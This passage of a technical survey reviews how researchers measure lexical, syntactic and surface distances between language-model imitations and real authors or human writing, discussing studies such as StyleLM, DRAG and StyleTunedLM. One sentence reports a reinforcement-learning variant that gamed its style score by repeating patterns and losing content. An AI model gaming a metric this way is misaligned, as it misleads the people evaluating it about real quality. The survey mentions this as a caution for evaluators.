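| Two sets of ten books by Kipling | about 0.4 |
| Two single books by Lincoln | about 7 |
| Two single books by Kipling | about 4 |

Lincoln and Kipling are about 39 times as far apart as two sets of Lincoln's books and 69 times as far apart as two sets of Kipling's. Wilde, however, is closer to Kipling than two sets of Kipling's books are to each other. Wilde and Kipling are indistinguishable by the unscaled surface score, although Kipling uses eleven times as many semicolons.

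Dividing the generated text's distance from the author by the human baseline gives a ratio that is easier to read. A ratio of 1 means the generated text is as close to the author as the author's own texts are to one another, and a ratio of 5 means it is five times as far away. The ratio does not depend on the units or the choice of logarithm, provided that the same program computed both distances.

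An evaluator can also divide the difference on each measure by that measure's typical variation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) does this using the variation between two parts of the same human text. This also solves the scaling problem. Lincoln and Kipling differ in sentence length by 3.2 times the typical variation between an author's books, and in paragraph length by 3.3 times. Paragraph length separates them just as well as sentence length, although it supplied only 2.4 per cent of the unscaled score.

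The baseline distance depends on which human samples are compared. Two halves of one novel share characters, setting and often a narrator, so they will usually be closer than two different novels by the same writer. A baseline from halves is therefore a stricter test for machine text. If the machine writes new stories, a baseline from different books seems fairer.

### How much text is enough

A short sample gives a poor estimate of an author's averages, and the errors almost always make the distance larger, so even a perfect imitator would be some distance from the target. The table shows roughly how much distance to expect by chance when the target author wrote the sample. It assumes that sentences average 20 words with a standard deviation of 15 (an invented figure), and that each sentence is independent of the others.

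| Sentences | Words | JSD from chance | Surface MSE from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.0005 | 0.045 |

The JSD between ten sentences by Lincoln and his own profile would typically be 0.05, which is more than the 0.032 between his profile and Kipling's. Real sentences are not independent, since dialogue and description come in runs, so the true figures are probably higher.

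Liu and colleagues generated 100 samples of 256 tokens for each author. Pooled, these contain around 1,000 sentences, which is ample for measuring sentence classes. If each sample were scored separately and the scores averaged, the result would mostly reflect noise. Some of the surface errors are as low as 0.002, which suggests that they pooled the samples. An error that small also means that the average sentence length was within 0.1 words of the target. Random variation would normally put even the author's own text further away than that, so the match must be partly luck.

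Eder's *Does size matter?* (2015) found that Burrows's Delta needs about 2,500 words to identify an author reliably for Latin prose, and about 5,000 for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian. Liu and colleagues cite the study for a range of 5,000 to 10,000 words, which is higher than the figures in its abstract. The Computational Stylistics Group, the research group behind the study, reports that with 63 English novels, more than 60 per cent of the attributions were wrong at 1,000 words.

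Eder later weakened the rule in *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017), testing 100 English novels one at a time with 100 random samples at each length. Fewer than 2,000 words were enough to identify the author of Henry James's *The Ambassadors* and many other novels. For John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress*, accuracy was unstable even in very long samples, and Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* was never attributed correctly at any length. Stevenson is one of the ten authors that Syed and colleagues asked their system to imitate. If his own novel can be mistaken for someone else's, a large distance from his profile is weak evidence that an imitation has failed.

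*Voice Under Revision* (2026) notes that researchers now apply Delta to short texts when they compare human and machine writing, although it is more common on longer ones. Nobody has published a minimum length for the framework's three distances, and Eder's figures don't transfer directly, because they concern hundreds of word frequencies and a choice between known authors. Eder also found that words drawn at random from a whole book identified its author much better than continuous passages of the same length. This finding partly carries over, because an evaluator can't count clauses in scrambled words but can draw whole sentences from all over a novel, or whole paragraphs when measuring paragraph length. The human baseline should use samples of the same size as the machine's, drawn the same way, or the ratio will partly reflect the difference in length.

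## Judging imitations of a named author

Researchers have mostly used the three distances to compare systems that imitate a particular author. Each team reports that its own system came closest to the targets, and on average it usually did. The results for individual authors and levels are less consistent, but more useful for understanding what the distances measure.

### Rewriting modern text in an older style

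To build their system, StyleLM, Syed and colleagues first trained a language model to predict hidden words in 4.6 million passages, mostly from Project Gutenberg books and the rest from Wikipedia, with 15 per cent of the words hidden. They then joined two copies of this model, one to read a passage and one to write it out again, and trained the pair on a single target author. They dropped about a tenth of the words from each of the author's passages and blanked out another tenth, and the pair learned to restore the original. A pair trained on Dickens will tend to turn a hotel review into something like Dickens, because it treats the review as another passage to restore.

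They trained a pair for each of ten authors, although the paper names only nine, including Dickens, Kipling, Hawthorne and Hardy. The texts to rewrite were reviews of hotels, cars and electronics, passages by Mark Twain, and a Wikipedia article on artificial intelligence.

The test compared StyleLM with three other models. The first was plain GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which continued a text from its opening. The second was GPT-2 with extra training on the target author's writing. The third was a general denoiser, built like StyleLM but trained to restore passages from the whole collection instead of one author's books. The table gives averages over the target authors, and a smaller distance is better.

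| Test text | System | Lexical | Syntactic | Surface | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 18.3 |
| | GPT-2 tuned to the author | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 24.3 |
| | General denoiser | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 41.1 |
| | StyleLM | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 43.4 |
| Mark Twain | GPT-2 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-2 tuned to the author | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 22.9 |
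| | General denoiser | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 31.7 |
| | StyleLM | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 34.4 |
| Wikipedia article | GPT-2 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 12.6 |
| | GPT-2 tuned to the author | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 15.4 |
| | General denoiser | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 23.7 |
| | StyleLM | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 26.7 |

BLEU, in the last column, measures how much of the original wording survives. It finds what share of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the input, then combines the four shares into a score out of 100. Syed and colleagues also report ROUGE, which instead measures how much of the input occurs in the output. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

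StyleLM rewrote "The staff was so polite and catered to our every need" in Hawthorne's style by changing "catered" to "kind". The rewrite keeps ten of the eleven words, eight of the ten word pairs, six of the nine triples and four of the eight runs of four. ROUGE-1 is 0.91, ROUGE-2 is 0.80 and BLEU is about 70, so changing one word lowers BLEU by about 30 points. A system that changed nothing would score 100, so BLEU means little without the style distances.

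StyleLM came closest to the target authors in all nine comparisons, but much of its advantage did not depend on author-specific training. The general denoiser, which had no such training, was within 0.02 of author-tuned GPT-2 every time and achieved between 44 and 79 per cent of StyleLM's improvement over plain GPT-2. One likely reason is that the targets all wrote in the nineteenth or early twentieth century, so prose that resembles old books in general is closer to each of them than the prose of GPT-2, which was trained on web text.

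The table also lacks a row for the original text, so it doesn't show how far the reviews were from Dickens before StyleLM rewrote them, or whether the general denoiser changed that distance at all. Twain's own prose may already have been closer to Hawthorne's than some of the imitations were.

For Shakespeare, Syed and colleagues could compare StyleLM with the system that Jhamtani and colleagues had trained on matching lines of modern and Shakespearean English:

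| System | Lexical | Syntactic | Surface | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 18.1 |
| GPT-2 tuned to Shakespeare | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 21.3 |
| General denoiser | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 30.2 |
| System trained on matching lines | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 31.3 |
| StyleLM | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 33.8 |

StyleLM, which doesn't need matching lines, did about as well as the older system except in sentence structure. The gap is probably due to its training. Matching lines show a system how Shakespeare would rearrange a modern sentence, but restoring damaged passages mostly teaches it to fill gaps and keep the existing order.

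### Small collections and a trained score

Singh and colleagues chose harder targets for DRAG in 2021. Albert Einstein, Michael Faraday and John Stuart Mill have relatively little text in the Gutenberg collection, and their vocabulary differed most from the collection's average. DRAG starts with two copies of a model tuned to the author, called the director and the generator. The director stays fixed and proposes eight rewrites of each passage. The generator trains only on proposals that score higher than the average of its own attempts on both content and style.

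The next table gives averages over the three authors. As noted earlier, its lexical and surface figures aren't comparable with those Syed and colleagues reported.

| Test text | System | Lexical | Syntactic | Surface | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | General denoiser | 0.232 | 0.132 | 2.74 | 59.5 |
| | StyleLM, rebuilt | 0.174 | 0.121 | 2.56 | 14.8 |
| | DRAG | 0.179 | 0.109 | 2.48 | 37.5 |
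| Passages by other Gutenberg authors | General denoiser | 0.218 | 0.120 | 2.48 | 56.5 |
| | StyleLM, rebuilt | 0.163 | 0.114 | 2.29 | 12.9 |
| | DRAG | 0.174 | 0.097 | 2.21 | 33.3 |

The rebuilt StyleLM preserved far less content than the original, with a BLEU of 14.8 on reviews compared with 43.4. Singh and colleagues attributed this to the small collections, because the parameters that connect the reading copy to the writing copy started out random and a few books were too little text to train them.

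The general denoiser changed the text least, so its distances from the target authors give a rough idea of where the reviews started. After DRAG rewrote the reviews, 77 per cent of that distance remained at the lexical level, 83 per cent at the syntactic level and 91 per cent at the surface level. The rewriting moved the reviews towards Einstein, Faraday and Mill but left them much closer to where they started.

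The vocabulary that brought the imitations closer to their targets partly reflected subject matter. Given "Leather seats are very comfortable" and Einstein as the target, DRAG produced "This moving hypothetical seats are very comfortable". Singh and colleagues cite "hypothetical" as a sign of Einstein's objective manner, but any physicist might use the word when writing about physics.

DRAG was trained on a score that included versions of the same three levels later used to evaluate it, so some improvement on them was to be expected. Singh and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards a higher score. In one variant, the model became good at taking on the style but learned to repeat certain patterns and lost the content. This is a reason to distrust small distances from any system trained on those distances.

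### Tuning Llama to ten authors

By 2024 the task had changed from rewriting a given text to writing a new one. Liu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, separately to each of ten authors from Samuel Richardson to George Orwell. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They used each book for only one of training, validation or testing. The tuned models, which they called StyleTunedLM, then continued 100 short openings, 50 written by GPT-4 and 50 made of the first six to eight words of sentences from the test books.

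For comparison, untuned Llama received five or ten excerpts by the author before each opening. The chat version of Llama received only the author's name and an instruction to write in that style. Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier to assign a text to one of the ten authors, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Method | Lexical | Syntactic | Surface | Classifier names the target (%) |
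|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five excerpts | 3.80 | 0.07 | 5.43 | 69 |
| Ten excerpts | 3.31 | 0.06 | 4.68 | 68 |
| Chat model with instruction | 2.67 | 0.15 | 3.78 | 26 |
| Tuned model | 1.39 | 0.06 | 2.04 | 88 |

The tuned model has the best averages, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the level. The chat model beats both kinds of excerpt at the lexical and surface levels, but its syntactic error is more than twice theirs. The classifier recognised the target in only a quarter of the chat model's texts.

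Most of this disagreement comes from Vernon Lee, a British writer of supernatural fiction and essays. The five-excerpt method had a surface error of 25.2 for her, so its average sentence was as much as 11 words too long or too short. Without her, the chat model has higher error than the five-excerpt method at the lexical level (2.84 against 2.53) and the surface level (3.90 against 3.24) as well. Each method has the lower lexical error for five of the ten authors. The chat model has the lower surface error for six, and the five-excerpt method has the lower syntactic error for nine. In this experiment, the shares of sentence types were the only part of the framework that clearly agreed with the classifier.

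The same caution applies to the tuned model's lead. It had the smallest error in only 12 of 30 cases across the ten authors and three levels, though Liu and colleagues describe it as consistently better. At the syntactic level its average error is 0.064, the same as for ten excerpts. Tuning improved the model's predictions of unseen text most for Richardson, yet the tuned model's lexical error for that author was the highest of the four methods, though all four errors were small.

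The clearest evidence that the distances respond to better imitation comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues changed only the amount of training text:

| Training text (tokens) | Lexical | Syntactic | Surface | Classifier names the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6.04 | 0.12 | 10.02 | 11 |
| 28,000 | 3.49 | 0.08 | 5.59 | 44 |
| 56,000 | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.27 | 81 |
| 80,000 | 1.39 | 0.07 | 2.04 | 88 |

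All four measures improve together and level off after 56,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. With 4,000 tokens, the classifier did no better than guessing. Large differences in quality therefore show up at every level, at least in averages over ten authors.

### Three levels or two?

Liu and colleagues' lexical and surface errors correlate at 0.99, as mentioned earlier, while the syntactic error correlates with each of them at only about 0.2. The three measures in this version of the framework therefore give about as much information as two would.

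A smaller experiment on Virginia Woolf is a partial exception. Liu and colleagues merged weights tuned to Woolf with weights tuned for following instructions, and tested different proportions on 20 prompts. Going from no Woolf weights to an equal mix cut the surface error from 4.74 to 2.49 but left the lexical error almost unchanged (3.45 and 3.37). With so few prompts, this result could be due to chance.

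The test of authorship attribution by Verma and Srinivasan gives a different answer. This is the test described earlier, in which they added features to an older attribution model, and the table shows the gains in percentage points:

| Texts | Older model (%) | Lexical | Syntactic | Surface | Sum of the three gains | Gain from adding all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgments, 3 judges | 91.51 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.09 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
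| News, 10 authors | 76.20 | 2.17 | 1.29 | 0.13 | 3.59 | 3.87 |
| News, 50 authors | 72.88 | 2.87 | 1.21 | 0.07 | 4.15 | 4.87 |
| Film reviews, 62 authors | 95.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 1.96 |

In all four collections, the gain from adding all the features is slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains. If the lexical and syntactic features largely overlapped, adding both would help little more than adding one, so word choice and sentence structure evidently gave the model different information about the authors.

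The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues used counts per sentence, which rise with sentence length, while Verma and Srinivasan's lexical features were shares, which don't. An evaluator who wants three independent levels should therefore avoid counts per sentence.

The surface features' small contribution is harder to interpret because the older attribution model already included many surface features. But Verma and Srinivasan also tested their features on predicting a text's emotion, where the older model had no style features, and the surface features made predictions slightly worse in four of five measurements. Predicting emotion is a different task from identifying an author, though, and Darmon and colleagues' success in identifying authors from punctuation alone shows that surface features can reveal a good deal about a writer.

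### Hawthorne's sentences and Orwell's names

Two results in Liu and colleagues' detailed tables contradict what they say about them. They write that the tuned model achieved a "notably reduced" surface error for Hawthorne. Its error was in fact the worst of the four methods:

| Method, with Hawthorne as target | Lexical | Syntactic | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five excerpts | 2.280 | 0.063 | 2.654 |
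| Ten excerpts | 3.738 | 0.082 | 4.455 |
| Chat model with instruction | 0.185 | 0.109 | 0.110 |
| Tuned model | 4.067 | 0.010 | 6.690 |

With a surface error of 6.69, the tuned model's average sentence could be almost six words longer or shorter than Hawthorne's, while the chat model's was within one word. The tuned model also had the worst lexical error, which is unsurprising because surface and lexical errors follow each other closely. But its mixture of simple, compound and complex sentences was the closest to any author in the whole experiment. Averaging the three levels would have combined an excellent result with a poor one.

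The other case concerns names. A tuned model can pick up an author's characters as easily as the author's style, and the Wodehouse model often wrote about Bingo and Aunt Agatha. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues excluded people's names from what the model learned to predict. They then gave both versions of each model 50 openings that end just before a name, such as a line of speech followed by "said". They report that hiding the names had "minimal effect on style alignment", and illustrate this with Wodehouse and Austen. The appendix has all ten authors, and Orwell's result is very different:

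| | Classifier names the target (%) | Lexical | Syntactic | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orwell, names included | 98 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 1.83 |
| Orwell, names hidden | 16 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 1.69 |
| Average of ten authors, names included | 91 | 3.57 | 0.07 | 6.31 |
| Average of ten authors, names hidden | 70 | 3.53 | 0.06 | 6.19 |

Accuracy fell for all ten authors, while the average distances hardly changed. The framework's three levels don't measure whatever the classifier had been using to recognise Orwell.

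Names can't fully explain the difference. Only 19 per cent of the names in the Orwell texts came from his books without hiding, and 9 per cent with it. For Wodehouse the share fell much further, from 50 to 23 per cent, yet accuracy only fell from 100 to 90 per cent. Some of the difference may lie in the stories that follow a name, since a story with Jeeves in it also has a valet and a certain kind of scene.

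Other classifiers rely on names too. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, trained one on five nineteenth-century novelists and measured which words and punctuation marks most affected its decisions. These included "Knightley", "Bennet" and "Elizabeth" for Austen, "Captain" and "whale" for Melville, and "Oliver", quotation marks and commas for Dickens. The researchers intend to reduce the role of names in later work.

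Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, state the underlying problem as a formula. They treat an author a as having a distribution of things to write about, C, and a distribution of ways to express any given content c, S. The texts that anyone can observe, T, are a mixture of the two:

$$T_a(t)=\int S_a(t\mid c)\,dC_a(c)$$

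Only S corresponds to what most people mean by style. A classifier trained on an author's books and a model tuned on them both learn from T. The framework's profile also describes T, since an evaluator computes it from the same books, but its sentence classes and comma counts happen to depend less on C than vocabulary does.

Wang and colleagues try to remove part of C during training. They have a language model restate each of the author's passages as neutral statements, and train a set of added weights on those statements. They use these weights to find the directions in the model's internal activations that carry most of the content, then block those directions while training a new set of weights on the author's real text. The resulting imitations were closer to the author's style than those of other methods and copied less from the training books. The same technique improved attribution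 by up to 29 per cent over the best earlier method.

The name experiment also shows that the type of opening can affect the surface error, which Liu and colleagues don't discuss. The ordinary tuned models had an average surface error of 2.04 with the 100 general openings and 6.31 with the 50 openings that lead up to a name. For Vernon Lee, the error rose from 2.3 to 24.3. The syntactic error barely changed. Openings with "said" invite dialogue, which tends to have short sentences, but the target profile describes whole books, including long passages of description. A model could therefore write good dialogue in Lee's style and still get a bad score. Comparing generated dialogue with the author's own dialogue would avoid this problem.

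### Imitation studies since 2025

Newer studies of imitation rarely compute the three distances, but many still compare features by hand. Some examine the variation that an average leaves out.

Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 115,471 sentences from their five novelists, each tagged by author. They plotted the distributions of 16 grammatical features in real and generated sentences, including sentence length, the longest path through the parse tree and the percentage of prepositional phrases. The distributions were mostly similar but differed for some authors. For example, the Austen model produced too few short sentences, and the Alcott model produced longer parse-tree paths than Alcott did. Rezaei and colleagues compared the plots by eye, without calculating a distance between distributions or including a human baseline. The model could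 also generate at most 64 tokens at a time, and they removed unfinished sentences, which would have excluded many very long sentences like those of Melville and Dickens.

Chat models without any tuning can match an author's average by accident. GPT-4o's ordinary short stories average about 15.0 words per sentence, less than a word away from the 14.2 of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Instructing it to imitate him changes the average to 13.5, which is hardly any closer. The instruction also takes its vocabulary further from Hemingway's. The novella has about 346 different words in every 1,000, GPT-4o's ordinary stories have 440, and its Hemingway imitations have 478. For Mary Shelley, the instruction raises the average sentence length to 17.7 words, and adding a long excerpt from *Frankenstein* to the prompt raises it to 19.8, but the novel itself averages 41.5 by the same count.

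In *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), Alsadhan had three models from 2024 each write 300 poems in the style of Walt Whitman, 300 in the style of William Wordsworth, 3,000 tweets in the style of Donald Trump and 3,000 in the style of Barack Obama. The prompts gave only the name and a topic. One of the measures was the Flesch reading ease score, which is close to the surface level because it depends on words per sentence and syllables per word. The table shows the median score for each set of texts, with the width of the middle half of the scores in brackets.

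| Target | Target's own texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 52.6 (55.3) | 47.3 (40.5) | 61.8 (27.9) | 58.0 (15.1) |
| Wordsworth | 68.1 (18.0) | 72.0 (12.4) | 68.3 (20.1) | 54.2 (12.0) |
| Trump | 66.7 (36.9) | 65.7 (18.2) | 64.6 (18.7) | 64.4 (11.8) |
| Obama | 51.9 (29.1) | 49.8 (22.9) | 55.7 (14.9) | 57.9 (13.9) |

The median readability scores of the imitations and the originals are often very close, and for Trump all three models are within 2.4 points. But the imitations' scores vary less than the originals' in 11 of the 12 cases, and the scores of Claude's Trump tweets vary only a third as much as those of Trump's own. An evaluator who compared only averages would call these good matches, although a reader of a few dozen imitation tweets might notice that they are all about equally easy to read. Average word length distinguishes the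 imitations more simply. It was greater than the target's in 11 of the 12 cases, and for Trump it was between 5.3 and 5.6 letters, compared with his 4.6.

Alsadhan also trained a classifier on only eight features, and it distinguished imitations from originals about as well as a neural network that read the full text. The most useful feature was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Trump's tweets had a median perplexity of 65, and the imitations had medians between 32 and 52. The framework has no equivalent measure. Alsadhan expanded contractions such as "don't" before the analysis, which removed a difference that the framework would have counted.

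How well a model imitates an author depends on the author as well as the model. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared three French literary authors with imitations by language models and found that the features that survived varied by author and by model. Averages over ten authors, like those for StyleLM and StyleTunedLM, can't show such differences.

Some evaluators now keep the levels but no longer count features. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns copyright under EU law, uses a language model to analyse six aspects of style and combine them into a judgement. Word choice and sentence structure each get 20 to 25 per cent of the weight, while punctuation forms part of "rhythm and flow", which gets 15 to 20 per cent. Tone gets about 5 per cent because it depends more on topic. This method can take account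 of irony or imagery, but nobody can recompute its score by hand.

*PersonalBench* (2026) gives reason to doubt such judges. It covers 50 people's online posts and 1,000 imitations. It compares the frequencies of ten punctuation marks and 60 function words, which the framework leaves out, and has a language model check each text for five traits of the author. The model found 43 per cent of the traits in the author's own unseen posts and 39 per cent in posts by other people, so it could barely tell the two apart. Style embeddings showed that every method of imitation produced texts less like the author's than a randomly chosen other person's posts were. Without the comparison with human posts, the trait scores would have suggested that some of the methods worked.

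Newer models still have this difficulty. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their reviews. They measured stylistic distance with style embeddings and set the threshold for success in advance, using human texts. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average and two by different people 0.371, and an imitation had to be within 0.265 of its target. Most models rarely managed this. The reviewers whose own texts were most consistent were the easiest to imitate.

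Gemini 3 Pro did best, but Gupta and Ishihara found that it had reused sentences and phrases from the sample reviews far more than human authors repeat themselves. The three distances would not catch this, because a copied sentence has the author's own words, clauses and commas. A system that stitched together passages from Dickens would score almost perfectly at every level. The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' tuned models, because Llama had probably seen most of the ten authors' books before any tuning. An evaluator can check for copying by counting the long word sequences that the generated text shares with the author's books, and comparing that with the overlap between two of the author's own books.

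## Comparing generated text with human writing in general

Researchers can also study how closely machine text resembles human writing in general, rather than the writing of a named author. They compare large collections, such as thousands of essays or abstracts by many people and as many texts from one or more language models. Most of this work aims either to detect generated text or to learn how models write when nobody asks for a particular style.

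An average roughly describes the habits of a single novelist, but an average over many writers may describe nobody's, which makes it harder to interpret. Suppose half the sentences in a human collection come from letters and average 10 words, and the other half come from reports and average 30, so the overall average is 20. If a model writes 20-word sentences in every letter and report, comparing the overall averages will show no difference, even though the model's sentences are twice as long as the human average in letters and a third shorter in reports.

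Some researchers therefore measure variety too. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) covers several registers, including conversation, how-to guides and stories, and adds up the variances of 67 linguistic features for each model. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) starts from 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 arXiv papers that people wrote before ChatGPT, which three models then polished. It compares the originals with the rewrites using Levene's test, which checks whether two groups are equally spread out. The rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals (87 per cent of the similarity scores were above 0.95), so a difference in spread would come mostly from wording and structure.

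### Overused words and repeated phrases

The best-known sign of machine writing is the overuse of a small set of words. For *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave six models 500-word human-written passages and asked for the next 500 words. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Readers notice such words, but they barely affect a profile of word choice because they are still rare. If people write "palpable" once in a million words (an invented rate), a model that uses it 100 times as often writes it only once in 10,000.

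Swapping common words for more formal ones affects a profile much more. Miletić and Falk, in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to 2024. About 13 per cent of the shared vocabulary became significantly more or less frequent. Some changes reflected the field's interests ("embedding" became less common and "prompt" more common), but others were stylistic, with "utilize" becoming more common relative to "use" and "subsequently" relative to "then". To separate the two kinds of change, they had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 paragraphs from 2022. The words that stood out in both comparisons were almost all general vocabulary, which suggests that language models caused the stylistic change. The polished paragraphs also had longer words, and words that people learn later in life. The framework's formal-informal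 scale should detect this kind of shift.

Students' vocabulary has changed in a similar way. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) examined 1,619 reports from an introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University. They listed the 50 verbs that each of four models used most, 97 different verbs in all, and compared how often these appeared in reports from 2021 and 2022 and in reports from 2024 and 2025. Of the 97 verbs, 39 became significantly more common and four became significantly less common. "Enhance" went from 14 uses to 122, making it about 7.6 times as frequent after adjusting for the larger amount of text in the later years. "Underscore" went from none to 35.

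Generated text also repeats whole phrases. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, counted words and phrases in 8 million tokens of human text and 8 million from a variety of models:

| | Human text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 122,758 | 46,260 |
| Different four-word sequences, as a share of all four-word sequences | 89% | 69% |
| Uses of "one of the most" | 870 | 2,787 |

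Massaro also compared a memoir that ChatGPT wrote in 2022 with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American autobiography. In the Adams excerpt, 99 per cent of four-word sequences are distinct, compared with 76 per cent in the ChatGPT memoir. The ChatGPT memoir uses "As an AI" 110 times, mostly at the start of a sentence, and "despite these challenges" 16 times.

Two books can't represent two populations, and Adams was an unusually careful stylist. The larger corpora are better evidence, but part of the gap may come from how the generated texts were produced. If several models answered the same prompts, their texts would share subjects and therefore phrases. Misspellings and other one-off words don't explain the gap, which remained after Massaro removed everything that occurred only once.

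Generated text can have less varied vocabulary than human writing across a collection and still have more variety within each document. Shan, Lee and Hao, in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that generated documents had a higher proportion of different words than human ones, by about two standard deviations. For example, if ten generated stories all use the same 300 different words, the collection contains only 300. Ten human stories might each use only 250 different words, but if 100 of those appear in every story and the other 150 appear in no other story, the collection contains 1,600. An evaluator should therefore measure variety both within documents and across the whole collection.

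### Denser sentences

Models trained to follow instructions write denser sentences than people. Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 features of grammar and wording from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("holding the lamp") two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier choosing among seven possible sources, human writers and six models, was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing.

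The framework's five sentence classes are poorly suited to detecting either habit. Because the rules treat an opening participial phrase as a separate clause, the models' frequent use of these phrases could even appear in a profile as too many compound sentences.

Colando and colleagues found the same habits in a group that included newer models. They compared continuations of 1,227 academic articles, written by each of GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 691 student reports from before ChatGPT and 278 articles by professional statisticians. The machine texts tended to have longer words and more participles, nominalisations, adverbs and adjectives placed before nouns. The students used more first-person pronouns and more "there are" sentences. A classifier using Biber's features sorted 1,470 unseen texts into machine, student and professional writing with only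 eight mistakes.

That success rate overstates the difference between people and machines, because the groups had different writing tasks. The models continued published papers from many fields, while the students analysed data on bike rentals or New York housing. The change in the students' writing is more informative, because the course offered the same four datasets throughout. Between the two periods, the average rate of participles rose by 0.93 standard deviations, word length by 0.89, adjectives before nouns by 0.50 and nominalisations by 0.41. The students made less use of two habits of the professional statisticians, using "be" as the main verb and leaving out who performed an action. Their prose had moved towards the models' style, and any likeness to expert writing seems to have been a by-product of that shift.

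Essays show a related shift in the parts of speech. In the experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with a language model had 50 per cent fewer pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. People who revised their own essays usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent.

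### Sentence structure in conversation

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, measured the structure of each turn in a conversation by parse depth, dependency length, the share of long dependencies and a score that combines depth with sentence length. A classifier using only these four measures distinguished English conversations between two people from chats between a person and a language model with 96 per cent accuracy.

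Much of this may have little to do with machines. The human conversations were transcripts of everyday speech, with its pauses and false starts, while the chats were typed, so the classifier may have learned to tell speech from writing. The chats were also shorter.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the two sides' sentences became more alike in complexity as a conversation went on. In 50 German conversations where one person explained a board game to another, the gap on the combined score narrowed in 76 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when the turns were shuffled. In 7,850 English chats with language models, it narrowed in 41 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when shuffled. But everyday English conversations between people also failed to converge on this score, so a lack of convergence does not reliably indicate a machine.

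*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) avoids the difference in setting by comparing each machine reply with the human reply at the same point in a dialogue. It used 707 English dialogues in which models had replaced one speaker's turns from the sixth turn onwards. Eberstadt counted how many grammatical patterns from the previous turn each reply reused, such as a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. All eight instruction-tuned models reused more patterns than the people did. Of the eight base models, which had been trained only to predict text, four reused more and four could not be distinguished from the people on this measure.

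Reply size explains much of the difference between the instruction-tuned and base models. A reply with more structure has more chances to overlap with any text, even an unrelated sentence. When Eberstadt compared replies with equal amounts of structure, the instruction-tuned models had about 40 per cent lower odds of reusing a pattern than the base models. Liu and colleagues' per-sentence word counts had the same weakness, since they rose with sentence length.

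### Punctuation and the spread of sentence length

There is less evidence on punctuation. In Miletić and Falk's study, the paragraphs that GPT-3.5 had polished contained more commas and fewer brackets than the originals, and possibly more dashes. They also contained more adverbial clauses, such as "because the oil had run dry", which may account for some of the extra commas.

The difference in brackets may be due more to references than to style. Researchers often put references in brackets, and GPT-3.5 often deleted references when asked to improve a text. Evaluators comparing punctuation in scientific writing should first remove the references from both the human and the generated texts.

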